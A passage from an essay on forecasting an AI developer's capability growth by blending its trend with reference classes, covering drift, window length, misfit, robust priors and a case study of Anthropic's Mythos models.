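This is the simplest form of the Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings. In each cycle, the filter first adds d to the variance of the old estimate, because the true rate may have changed. It then takes a weighted average of the old estimate and the new measurement, where the weight on the new measurement is Z, called the "gain".

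In the five-technology example from the previous section, τ² was 0.18 and the noise variance was 0.06, so the weight on the first year's measurement is 0.75. If the true rate never changes, the weight on the newest measurement falls to 0.43 in the second year, 0.30 in the third and 0.10 by the tenth, because all the years are equally informative. If the rate drifts with an assumed variance of 0.03, the weight falls only to 0.56 in the second year and 0.51 in the third, then settles at 0.50. The newest year then gets half the weight, the year before gets a quarter, and so on.

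Drift also keeps the error variance in the estimated rate from falling below 0.03, however long the record grows. Without drift, the variance would shrink towards zero.

Under these assumptions, the reference mean has a weight of only 0.05 after three years, about half what it would be without drift. The weight is lower because the true rate can drift any distance from the reference class, with no tendency to return.

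Growth rates may instead tend to return towards the class average, in which case the reference class stays relevant however long the developer's record is. If a developer's lead over the class average shrinks by a fifth each year on average, its current rate should get a weight of only 0.8 when forecasting next year's rate and 0.64 for the year after, even if the current rate is known exactly. With a current rate of 1.6 doublings a year and a class average of 1.0, the forecast growth rate two years from now would be 1.38 doublings a year.

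### Sixty seasons of baseball

Insurance records rarely cover the same customers for decades, so Mahler's *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters* studied baseball teams. Mahler used the share of games that each of 16 teams lost in every season from 1901 to 1960, and predicted each team's share for the next season from its past record and the league average of 50%.

The teams differed by more than luck could explain, but each team's quality also changed over time. In the National League, the correlation between a team's results one season apart was 0.65. It fell to 0.31 at five seasons apart and 0.10 at ten. If the teams' underlying quality had been constant, the correlation would not have depended on the number of seasons between results.

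The table gives Mahler's results for different numbers of past seasons. Errors are mean squared errors in ten-thousandths, so 52 corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 percentage points.

| Seasons used | Best total weight if all count equally | Error, equal weights | Error, best weight for each season | Error, ignoring the league average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 52 | 52 | 63 |
| 2 | 70% | 54 | 51 | 58 |
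| 4 | 74% | 57 | 48 | 52 |
| 10 | 67% | 70 | 47 | 50 |

When Mahler gave every season equal weight, each extra season made the forecasts worse, and the best total weight on a team's record peaked at 74% and then fell. Old seasons helped a little when each season had its own weight. With four seasons, about 56% of the weight went to the latest, 20% to the other three combined and a quarter to the league average.

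The right weight also fell as the forecast horizon grew. With one National League season of data, the right weight was 68% for the following season, 51% for the season after that and 33% for the fifth season ahead. If fast growth tends to fade, a forecaster should therefore usually give a developer's current trend less weight in a three-year forecast than in a one-year forecast.

A reference mean is probably less useful for forecasting technology than for forecasting baseball. Every baseball game has one winner and one loser, so the league average is always 50%, but nobody knows the average growth rate of a technology class that precisely. Technologies may also change more slowly than teams. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, forecasts kept improving as the record lengthened to 16 yearly changes, whereas Mahler's equally weighted forecasts were best with one season of data.

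### Estimating how quickly old data lose value

Actuaries have often used judgment to decide how quickly to discount old data. In *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, Morris (2026) estimates the rate of discounting from the data, along with the credibility weight and the benchmark that receives the remaining weight. Morris tested the method on ten years of results from 96 American commercial car insurers, holding back the last two years.

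The new model's squared error was 25% lower than that of standard Bühlmann–Straub credibility, with a 90% interval of 7% to 42%. But this gain came from several changes, including letting the weight depend more flexibly on an insurer's size. A version of the standard method with separate fixes for each weakness came within about 2.5% of the new model overall, though it did worse for small insurers. On a second type of insurance, all the methods performed about equally well.

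The best rate of discounting older years varied with the insurer's size. For the largest insurers, each year had about 0.13 times the weight of the year after it, compared with 0.84 for medium-sized insurers and 0.60 for small ones. Large insurers have less noisy results, so one recent year is more informative about them, which agrees with the Gerber–Jones formula. Small insurers don't fit this pattern, because their results are noisier than those of medium-sized insurers and their older years should therefore have been more useful.

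Morris could estimate these rates from 96 insurers. Eight or ten frontier models from a single AI developer are too few for a reliable estimate, so a capability forecaster would have to estimate the rates from the reference class or assume them.

### How long a window to use

A simpler way to discount old data is to fit the trend only to models released within a recent window. A short window picks up a real change sooner, but it greatly increases s², which moves weight to the reference class.

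The table below shows the trade-off using an invented record for a developer that releases a model every three months. The developer's true growth rate was 13.6 AECI points a year until six months ago, when it rose to 28.8. Scores scatter around the true path with a standard deviation of 2 points. The reference mean is 9 points a year and τ is 4.

| Window | Models | Average fitted slope | s² | Z | Forecast (points a year) |
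|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 | 16.4 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 15.9 |
| 1 year | 5 | 21.2 | 6.4 | 0.71 | 17.7 |
| 6 months | 3 | 28.8 | 32 | 0.33 | 15.6 |

The six-month window estimates the new slope correctly on average, but it produces the lowest forecast. Its estimate is so noisy that two thirds of the weight goes to a reference class that grows at 9 points a year. The one-year window produces the best forecast, though it is still far below the true rate of 28.8 points a year.

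If the growth rate had never changed, the three windows would give forecasts of 13.3, 12.3 and 10.5. A forecaster who shortens the window to detect acceleration sooner could therefore predict a slowdown with no evidence for it in the developer's data or in anything else about the developer.

As with the prior on τ, it's safer to choose the window in advance. Otherwise the forecaster will tend to shorten it after surprising scores, some of which are high by luck.

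### What happened after Mythos Preview

This problem arose in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line. Anthropic's estimate of the new growth rate depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

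Anthropic recalculated these ratios after removing groups of benchmarks and models, and reported that they were relatively stable. It said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said that earlier AI models had not helped significantly. It could not publish the details, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust. If Anthropic is right, a one-time jump is more plausible, because one discovery need not lead to another. Faster growth would be more likely to last if AI models were speeding up the research.

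The next models didn't continue the steep trend. Opus 4.7, released later in April, was near the old trend, and Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as on-trend too. These models are weak evidence against faster growth at the frontier, because they are in a different class from Mythos and scored lower than Mythos Preview.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, is a better comparison. It scored 161.3, with a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. Mythos Preview is at about 161 on the April chart, so the gain over two months was close to zero. The old pace would have added 2.3 points, a pace of 28.8 would have added 5.0, and a pace of 67.4 would have added 11.6. The fastest pace therefore looks unlikely, but the error bars are too wide to distinguish the other two. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic refits the whole index for each report, which slightly changes the older scores.

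Opus 5 scored 162.1 later in the summer, making it the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not read this as another change in slope, though it called the picture "not conclusive". The result does suggest that the higher level was not just a lucky score for one model, since a second class of models had now reached it. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a non-frontier model, even though its score was nominally the highest yet, 0.8 points above Mythos 5. That lead is much smaller than the error in either score.

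In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had made modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in chemical and biological evaluations. Modest gains would be consistent with a return to slower progress, but tests in one field are weak evidence about the overall trend.

By November, METR's estimate of 1.9, which included unreleased models, had strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) cited that estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* when objecting to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's threshold for automated research. The threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size, so a forecaster could accept METR's growth rate and still agree with Anthropic's decision.

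### Level shift or slope change

A level shift raises every later forecast by the same amount, while a slope change raises forecasts by more each year. The table projects four interpretations of the April result forward. In the first, Mythos Preview was only ahead of schedule, and later models return to the old trend.

| Reading of Mythos Preview | Growth afterwards (points a year) | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years |
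|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | 13.6, after losing the lead | 7.8 | 21.4 |
| Level shift | 13.6 | 13.6 | 27.2 |
| Slope change, break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 57.6 |
| Slope change, break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 134.8 |

For a level shift, the forecaster should start from the new, higher level and blend the old slope with the reference mean. Fitting one line through the whole record would count the jump twice, once in the starting level and again in the slope. Suppose a developer releases eight models at three-month intervals on a steady trend of 13.6 points a year, then jumps 5.8 points above that trend and releases four more at the same intervals and growth rate. A single line through all twelve has a slope of 16.2 points a year, although growth was 13.6 points a year except at the jump.

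Adding a step to the regression fixes this, but with the same scatter it makes s² about three times as large as for a single line. Fitting a separate line to the last four models makes s² about 29 times as large. Bühlmann and Bühlmann (1999), in *Selection of Credibility Regression Models*, note that every extra parameter usually adds to the variance of the prediction, so the true model is often not the one that predicts best.

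For example, suppose growth rose by 4 points a year after the jump, but only three models have come out since, over six months. With a scatter of 2 points, the separate line has an expected squared error of 32, compared with about 16 for a line that allows a step but keeps the old slope. If growth had risen by 15 points a year, the separate line would be far better. A forecaster who can't tell which case applies can give each a probability, calculate a blended forecast under each, and average the forecasts using those probabilities.

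### Which models would settle it

The level-shift forecast and the 28.8-point forecast move apart by 15.2 points a year. The interval for Mythos 5 implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.9 if their errors are independent. The two forecasts will then be two standard errors apart after four to five months. If the true error bars are twice the published length, this will take about nine months, until early 2027. Separating a level shift from a more modest rise in growth would take longer.

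The most useful evidence would come from new Mythos models released well after April 2026. An Opus model that catches up with Mythos mostly shows that the gap between the two classes has narrowed. Several Mythos models released in the same month would reduce the noise in the level but add little information about the slope. Anthropic would also need to score the old and new models in the same refit of the index, using benchmarks hard enough for both.

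With those conditions met, a frontier model released in April 2027 should score about 14 points above Mythos Preview if the April 2026 jump was a level shift, and about 29 points above it if growth had risen to 28.8 points a year. A gain of about 8 points would suggest that Mythos Preview had arrived early.

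## When a poorly matched reference class makes the forecast worse

The credibility weight gives the smallest error on average across a reference class. But someone forecasting a single AI developer has only one case, often picked because it looks unusual. If the developer's true growth rate is far from the reference mean, blending pulls a roughly correct trend towards that mean and makes the forecast worse.

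### How much misfit a blend can tolerate

Let d be the misfit, which is the developer's true growth rate, g, minus the reference mean, m. The blend's error is then

Z(b − g) − (1 − Z)d

The first term is sampling noise, which averages zero. The second would be the same however many times the developer's record could be rerun. Squaring the error and averaging it gives

mean squared error = Z²s² + (1 − Z)²d²

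The developer trend alone has a mean squared error of s², so the blend is better only if

Z²s² + (1 − Z)²d² < s²

Moving Z²s² to the right leaves (1 − Z²)s² there, which equals (1 − Z)(1 + Z)s². Dividing both sides by (1 − Z)² gives

d² < s²(1 + Z) / (1 − Z)

With the standard weight, Z = τ² / (τ² + s²), the right-hand side simplifies to s² + 2τ². In the five-technology example, s² is 0.06 and τ² is 0.18, so d² must be below 0.42. The break-even misfit is the square root, 0.65 doublings a year. The reference mean was 1.0, so blending improves the forecast for a developer whose true rate is between 0.35 and 1.65 and worsens it for one outside that range. The developer in the example had a measured trend of 1.8, but the measurement is noisy, so its true rate could still be within the range.

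The table gives the mean squared error for several misfits. The developer trend alone has an error of 0.060. The last column uses the best weight for someone who knew the size of the misfit but not its direction.

| Misfit (doublings a year) | Z = 0.5 | Z = 0.75 | Z = 0.9 | Best weight if the size were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
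| 0.42 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 0.65 | 0.121 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1.0 | 0.265 | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 1.5 | 0.578 | 0.174 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| 2.0 | 1.015 | 0.284 | 0.089 | 0.059 |

A poorly matched reference class can increase the forecast's squared error without limit, but even a perfectly matched one removes only 44% of it at Z = 0.75. At the same Z, a misfit of 2 doublings a year makes the squared error almost five times as large. A misfit that large is plausible, since METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year, which would be 2.3 above this class's average.

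If the true rates of genuine class members are normally distributed, about 13% of them are beyond the break-even misfit in this example, and the share can't exceed 16% if τ² is correct. The credibility weight already allows for these members, so the danger is a developer that doesn't belong in the class at all.

### The Clemente problem

Statisticians know this danger from a baseball example. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used 18 players' batting averages after 45 at-bats each to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. They moved each player's average about four fifths of the way towards the group average of 0.265. This cut total squared error by more than two thirds. The adjusted average was more accurate than the player's own average for 15 of the 18 players, but not for the other three.

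One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, who had started the season at 0.400. The blend predicted 0.290, and he finished at 0.346. His early average was 0.054 too high and the blend was 0.056 too low. Fans already knew that Clemente was an unusually good hitter, but the formula treated most of his lead as luck. Efron (2010) called this the "Clemente problem" in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*.

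A misfit arises when the forecaster knows something about a case that its reference class doesn't reflect. Clemente's earlier seasons are one example, and evidence that a developer has automated much of its research would be another. Picking a developer because it has the highest score in the class doesn't create a misfit by itself. Efron discusses a study of 6,033 genes in which blending lowered the top gene's score from 5.29 to an estimate of 4.11. If the assumed distribution of true effects is right, that estimate needs no further correction for selecting the top gene, because the blending already allows for luck.

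### Fixed, corrected and estimated weights

The harm from a poorly matched reference class depends on how the forecaster sets Z. If Z is fixed, the error keeps growing as the match gets worse, as in the columns for 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

If the forecaster knows the size of the misfit but not its direction, d² can replace τ² in the credibility formula:

Z = d² / (d² + s²)

The mean squared error is then Zs², which is always below s². As the misfit grows, Z approaches 1 and the gain from blending shrinks towards zero without turning negative. A forecaster who also knew the direction of the misfit could correct the reference mean.

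*Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (Tarima, Calderazzo and Homan, 2025) derives the equivalent formula for adding outside data to a new study. The paper uses the formula as a lower bound on the error, because nobody knows the true misfit in practice.

A forecaster who doesn't know the size of the misfit can still allow for it by treating it as extra variance. Suppose the average growth of the developer's group could be above or below the class average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year. Adding the variance of that difference, 0.25, to τ² gives 0.43, which raises Z from 0.75 to 0.88 and gives an expected squared error of 0.053. Keeping Z at 0.75 would give an expected squared error of 0.061, slightly worse than ignoring the class.

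That protection depends on knowing the variances, and having to estimate them reduces the gain. Efron and Morris show that when the weight is estimated from k equally noisy cases and the group mean is known, on average (k − 2)/k of the ideal reduction in squared error remains. If the mean must also be estimated from those cases, the fraction is (k − 3)/k. Five past technologies and one developer make six cases, so the expected reduction halves, from 25% to about 12%. With three cases, there is no reduction. The usual practice of replacing negative variance estimates with zero improves these figures a little.

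Estimating the misfit from the developer's own record is even harder. Tarima and colleagues compared rules for a case where the outside average is known almost exactly and misfits are typically about as large as the standard error of the new data. A fixed weight of one half cut the typical error to 0.68 times that of the new data alone. A weight recalculated each time from the observed gap between the new data and the outside average cut it only to 0.83, because noise in the gap made the weight noisy too. The ideal weight would have cut it to 0.53.

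### Checking for a conflict

The obvious way to look for misfit is to compare the gap between the two estimates with the gap that chance would produce:

(b − m) / √(s² + τ²)

If the developer belongs to the class and everything is normally distributed, this ratio should be between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The developer in the example has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.49 = 1.63, which isn't unusual enough to count as a conflict.

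But the check misses many harmful misfits. It raises a flag only when the gap exceeds 0.96 doublings a year, while blending starts to do harm at a true misfit of 0.65. The chances of a flag are:

| True misfit (doublings a year) | Chance that the check flags it |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 56% |
| 1.25 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 99% |

These figures also hold only if the forecaster knows m and τ². With only five technologies, the reference mean has its own variance of 0.045, and the multiplier should be about 2.8 instead of 1.96 because τ² is uncertain. The gap would then have to be about 1.5 to count as a conflict.

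A poorly matched class can do more harm when its members are similar, because the combined forecast then gives the class more weight. If τ were 0.1, the weight on the developer's own trend, Z, would be only 0.14. For a developer with a misfit of 0.5, the combined forecast would then have three times the squared error of the developer's own trend, and the check would miss the problem about half the time. In the example's more varied class, the same misfit is harmless.

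A single developer's record can't do much better than this, because the gap b − m contains all the noise in b, plus any error in m. Tarima and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the misfit is therefore always at least as large as uncertainty about the quantity being estimated. A forecaster who could measure the misfit precisely could add it to the reference mean instead of blending.

A flag also doesn't show which source is wrong. The reference class may be wrong, or the developer's trend could be too high because of a lucky score or benchmarks that favour its newest models. Zhao and Poudyal (2023), in *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing*, deal with the second possibility by capping extreme observations before calculating the credibility estimate. A forecaster could similarly cap how far any model's score may be from the trend line. With eight models, though, a rule that caps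 the top 10% caps nothing, because 10% of eight is less than one. A stricter rule would often cap the newest model's score and so hide the start of a real acceleration.

Some researchers pool the two sources if the check finds no conflict and discard the outside data otherwise. This does the most damage when the misfit is moderate. If the forecaster uses only the reference mean when the ratio (b − m)/s is within ±1.96, and only the developer trend otherwise, the mean squared error reaches about 2.5 times s² at a misfit of 2.2 standard errors. That misfit is large enough to be harmful but goes undetected about 40% of the time.

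Running the check only when the answer is unwelcome is even worse. Suppose the developer belongs to the class, but the forecaster drops the class whenever it would lower the forecast. In the example, this loses half the benefit of blending and makes forecasts too high by an average of 0.05 doublings a year. Someone who dislikes high forecasts could bias them downward in the same way. As with the prior on τ, the forecaster should settle the threshold and its consequences in advance. Publishing the forecast with and without the class also lets readers see how much the decision matters.

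### When both sources share an error

So far, the errors in the two sources have been independent. If they are correlated, averaging cancels less of the error. Let t² be the average squared error of the reference mean as an estimate of the developer's rate (which is τ² if m is known), and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. The best weight on the reference mean is

1 − Z = (s² − ρst) / (s² + t² − 2ρst)

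This follows from Tarima and colleagues' formula for the best mix, which includes the covariance between the sources. The formula's denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive, and the reference mean gets a positive weight only if the correlation ρ is below s/t. The reference mean is usually the less accurate source, in which case s/t is the smaller standard error divided by the larger one.

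In the example, the ratio is 0.245 / 0.424, or 0.58. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the best Z from 0.75 to 0.84 and shrink the reduction in squared error from 25% to 8%. If the forecaster didn't notice the correlation and kept Z at 0.75, any correlation above 0.38 would make the blend worse than the developer trend alone.

Shared errors are most likely when the reference class consists of other AI developers. If a set of benchmarks exaggerates the progress of all recent models, it raises both the developer's trend and the reference mean. Suppose this shared error accounts for half of s², or 0.03. No choice of weight can remove it, because it affects both sources equally. The best weight on the developer's trend is then 0.86, and blending cuts the squared error by only 7%.

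A future chip shortage would also make both figures too high. Forecasts based on solar panels and hard drives share fewer of these errors with an AI developer's trend, but they are more likely to match the developer poorly, so the forecaster has to weigh the risk of shared errors against the risk of a poor match.

### Widening the variance

The simplest safeguard is to increase τ² beyond what the class data suggest. Doubling it in the example raises Z to 0.86 and the break-even misfit from 0.65 to 0.88 doublings a year. With a misfit of 2 doublings a year, the combined forecast's squared error is then about twice that of the developer trend alone, instead of nearly five times.

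The drawback is a less accurate forecast when the developer does belong to the reference class. The expected squared error rises from 0.045 to 0.048, so the forecaster loses about a fifth of the benefit.

In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Pérez (2025) argue that a wider variance doesn't solve the Clemente problem because it reduces the pull toward the mean by the same proportion for every player, including the average players who benefit most from that pull. They want a rule that pulls strongly on cases near the mean and little or not at all on distant ones. This matters less to someone forecasting a single developer, with no other estimates to consider. But the forecaster still has to choose a rule without knowing whether the developer is ordinary or exceptional, so one that treats the two differently could be useful.

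### Limiting how far the forecast can move

In an earlier paper, Efron and Morris noted that the usual Bayesian estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the assumed mean. They proposed compromises called "limited translation" estimates, which follow the Bayesian estimate unless that would move them more than a set distance from their own data.

With 18 players, the expected squared error of the ordinary blend for a single player could be as high as 4.60 times that of the player's own average. Efron and Morris showed that letting the blend move each estimate no more than 0.68 standard errors from the player's own average reduced this worst case to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the blend's overall reduction in error. The limit raised Clemente's prediction from 0.290 to 0.351, close to the 0.346 he achieved.

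The limit made the forecast worse for Thurman Munson, another star, who started the season at 0.178 and finished it at 0.316. The ordinary blend predicted 0.244, while the limited one stayed closer to his bad start and predicted 0.218. Munson had the largest error of any player under every method. Overall, a looser limit beat the ordinary blend that season, but the tighter one that suited Clemente did worse. A limit helps when a player's extreme record reflects ability and hurts when it reflects luck, and 45 attempts are too few to tell the difference.

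If blending can move the developer's trend by at most c standard errors, the growth forecast's mean squared error stays below (1 + c²)s², where s is the trend's standard error, however poorly the class fits. With a limit of half a standard error, blending can't raise the mean squared error by more than 25%. If the developer does belong to the class, the expected squared error in the example is 0.047, which preserves 85% of the benefit of unrestricted blending. The blended forecast rises from 1.6 to 1.68 because the limit lets the developer's trend of 1.8 move by at most 0.12.

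Limiting how far blending can move the forecast from the developer's own trend works well for someone who is forecasting a single developer and doubts the reference class. The limit protects only against harm from blending, however. If the developer's trend is wrong because of a bad benchmark, the limit keeps the forecast close to that wrong trend.

### Borrowing rules from clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they add control patients from earlier trials to a small new one. The earlier patients may have been sicker or had different care. If the groups are poorly matched, the researchers risk approving a drug that doesn't work.

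*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes a trial that compared the drug secukinumab with a placebo. The trial had only six placebo patients, so the researchers also used data on 179 placebo patients from eight earlier trials. The earlier data implied a response rate of about 26%, and the new result, one response in six, was consistent with that. But if four of the six had responded, ordinary borrowing from the earlier trials would have given an estimate of 31%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%, despite a response rate of two thirds among the new patients.

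A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the old data don't apply. The researcher gives some probability to a second, much vaguer distribution and updates that probability using the new data. In the trial example, the probability of four responders out of six is 4.3% under the historical distribution and 14.3% if every response rate is equally likely. If the researcher starts with a 10% chance that the history is irrelevant, this result raises that chance to 27% and the estimated response rate to about 39%.

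The same calculation works for growth rates. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the weight on the vague part as a measure of scepticism about the past data. An example in *bayprior* (2026), a paper about software for these priors, sets this weight at 20%. Suppose, then, that a developer has an 80% chance of belonging to the five-technology class and a 20% chance of following a much wider distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings a year. A measured trend of 1.8 doublings a year hardly changes these odds. At 2.4, the probability that the developer belongs to the class falls to 24%, and at 3.0 it falls below 1%.

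The vague distribution mustn't be too wide. If its standard deviation were 15 instead of 1.5, it would spread its probability over absurd growth rates, and a trend of 2.4 would be unlikely under it as well as under the reference class. The developer would then still have a 67% chance of belonging to the class. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox. In trials, a common solution is to make the vague distribution as informative as a single patient. A growth forecaster has no equivalent unit and must decide what range of rates would be plausible for a technology unlike any in the class.

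Mixtures also fail when the misfit between old and new data is moderate. In simulations with 20 current and 15 earlier patients, Weru and colleagues found that errors peaked when the misfit was about twice the standard error of the old data. A misfit of that size is large enough to mislead but too small for the model to discard the old data. In their two-group trials, the false-positive rate was 2.5% without borrowing. With borrowing and equal starting odds on the two distributions, it could rise to about 5% if the old and new control groups differed by up to half a standard deviation of patient outcomes.

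A mixture can also produce two separate peaks, one near the reference class and the other near the new data. The average may then lie between them, at a value that neither explanation supports. In that case, publishing a forecast for each peak, with its probability, would be more informative.

Heavy-tailed priors have a similar effect without a separate vague part. They give extreme cases more probability than a normal distribution does, so the class influences the estimate less as the gap between the class and the data grows. Using one such prior, the Cauchy distribution, Pericchi and Pérez predicted 0.314 for Clemente and cut the total squared error by 5% compared with the ordinary blend, though Munson's prediction again got slightly worse. Pericchi and Pérez also show that a heavy-tailed prior is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior combined with a heavier penalty for errors on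 exceptional cases. A forecaster who considers missing an unusual acceleration an especially serious error could choose a heavy-tailed prior for that reason.

Estimating how heavy the tails should be takes data. Venter and Sahin (2019), in *Semiparametric Regression for Dual Population Mortality*, used the death rates of Danish and Swedish men. They warn that tuning the amount of shrinkage by searching for the best score on held-out data may pick a setting that scored best by chance. A growth forecaster with data on only five technologies would have almost no information about the tails, and so would have to choose their shape in advance.

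The power prior, the last of the trial methods, counts each past observation as a fraction of an observation. For normal distributions, a fraction of one half doubles the variance of the historical estimate, so a fixed discount has the same effect as increasing τ². Some researchers estimate the fraction from how well the old and new data agree. In the growth example, one such rule applies no discount to the class while the gap is below 0.49 doublings a year, then a heavier discount as the gap grows.

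The table shows what each rule would forecast, in doublings a year, for three measured trends. The reference mean is 1.0 throughout.

| Rule | Trend of 1.8 | Trend of 2.4 | Trend of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blend | 1.60 | 2.05 | 2.50 |
| τ² doubled | 1.69 | 2.20 | 2.71 |
| Movement limited to half a standard error | 1.68 | 2.28 | 2.88 |
| Mixture, 80% class and 20% vague | 1.64 | 2.29 | 2.94 |
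| Discount estimated from the gap | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.97 |

At 1.8, the rules differ by only 0.13 doublings a year, about half the standard error of the trend. At 3.0, they differ by almost half a doubling a year, and the ordinary blend is far below the rest.

### No rule is best for every misfit

Tarima and colleagues tested most of these rules against three patterns of misfit. Each figure in the table is the typical error averaged over that pattern, where 1 is the error from using the new data alone. Misfits are measured in standard errors of the new data.

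| Rule | Small misfits (standard deviation 1) | Moderate misfits (standard deviation 1.7) | Any misfit up to 32, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of one half | 0.68 | 0.91 | 7.91 |
| Weight estimated from the gap | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Test for conflict, then pool or discard | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Discount estimated from the gap | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Limited translation | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
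| Heavy-tailed prior | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Ideal weight, with the misfit known | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The fixed weight is the best practical rule when misfits are small and by far the worst when they can be huge. Testing and then pooling does poorly in the first two columns because it makes an all-or-nothing choice from a noisy measurement. Limited translation is close to the best for small misfits and is the best practical rule for moderate ones. Its error stays above 1 when misfits are huge because it always moves the estimate part of the way towards the reference mean, even when that mean is badly matched. The limit in this comparison was about one standard error, and a tighter limit would reduce this excess error.

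The choice therefore depends on which mismatches the forecaster considers likely, and the developer's data can't settle that. In an example on infant mortality, Tarima and colleagues combined data on 94 extremely premature babies in Wisconsin with a national rate based on 20,000. They chose how sensitive the rule should be to conflict between the two sources by comparing how much it could raise or lower the mean squared error, without using the observed rates. Their choice could raise the error by at most 25%, and would lower it by about 50% if the two true rates were the same. A capability forecaster could likewise decide how large an increase in error to accept, then pick the limit or the variance that stays within it.

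### Which other cases are relevant?

All these rules reduce the damage from a bad reference class but don't help find a better one. Efron asks which other cases are relevant to the one in question, and illustrates the difficulty with a study that compared brain scans of six dyslexic and six non-dyslexic children at 15,443 points. A single analysis of all the points found significant differences at 198. When the brain was split into front and back halves, for no scientific reason, separate analyses found 281 in the front and none in the back.

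A technology forecaster can change the result in the same way by separating hardware from software, or digital products from physical ones. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, calls it a leap of faith to assume that outside information is relevant and accurate. The leap is small when a doctor says that a third of twins are identical, since the figure may rest on millions of births. It would be much larger if the doctor had seen only three pairs of twins, and most reference classes for AI are closer to that size.

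With plenty of data, researchers can test relevance directly. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) proposes a "relevance function", which compares the distribution of results for cases like the target with the distribution for all cases. If the two distributions match, the whole group is an acceptable reference class. The paper's example uses kidney function data from 157 volunteers, but five technologies are too few to estimate either distribution.

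A forecaster can also adjust the cases instead of excluding them. Efron uses the same kidney data to estimate the score of a potential donor aged 55. Only one volunteer was that age, so Efron fits a line through all 157 and reads off the value at 55. A forecaster could likewise relate growth rates to features such as the length of a product's design cycle, then estimate the reference mean for a technology with the developer's features. But each extra feature requires more data, and the method can't adjust for a feature that no past technology had, such as doing much of its own research.

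The forecaster can also keep several classes and give each a probability. Suppose we add a hypothetical class with a mean of 2.0 to the one with a mean of 1.0, and both have the same τ². For a measured trend of 1.8, the two classes give forecasts of 1.85 and 1.60, respectively. If they start out equally likely, the measured trend raises the probability of the faster class to 78%, and the combined forecast is 1.79. If the faster class starts with a probability of 20%, the combined forecast is 1.72. Averaging guards against relying entirely on the wrong class, but the forecast still depends on the starting probabilities and the choice of classes.

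Letting a computer form the classes can put technologies with short records in the wrong class, because short records often contain extreme growth rates. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) describes the same problem in group life insurance. When insurers cluster economic sectors by their raw death rates, small sectors with no deaths end up in the safest group, and a single death can move one to the riskiest. The paper applies credibility weighting to each sector first and then clusters the results. A forecaster sorting technologies into fast and slow groups should do the same, or a few lucky years could put a technology in the fast group.

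*Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) suggests an extension in which each past trial has its own probability of being comparable. Applied to technologies, this would let a forecaster give memory chips a high probability and polystyrene a low one. But with five technologies, it adds five probabilities that the data can barely inform, so the forecaster would have to set most of them by judgment.

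Nested classes, with other AI developers inside and past technologies outside, limit the damage in a simpler way. Suppose the inner class's mean gets a quarter of the weight in the forecast, and past technologies supply a fifth of that mean. Past technologies then have 5% of the total weight. If their average is wrong by 2 doublings a year, the forecast moves by 0.1 doublings a year, compared with 0.5 if they had been the only reference class. The inner class still has the shared benchmarks and shared shocks described above, and the outer class has too little weight to offset them much.

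In *Comment*, a reply to Efron, Kass (2010) doubts that a general theory can determine which evidence is relevant, and recommends studying how the method connects to the scientific problem in each application. For an AI developer, that means asking what drives its growth and which past technologies had the same drivers. Kass adds that statistical uncertainty is usually smaller than all the other, unquantified uncertainties in an investigation. If that holds here, s² and τ² calculated from the data understate the error of any blended forecast, which needs a wider range than the formula gives.

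## Testing whether blending improves accuracy

To test whether a blend is more accurate in practice, someone has to make forecasts with and without the other cases and compare both with what happened, because formulas can't show this. Researchers have tried versions of this test for product sales and mortality, and economists have compared many ways of weighting forecasts. Using several other cases often improves accuracy, but fine-tuning the weights often doesn't.

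### Borrowing from earlier products

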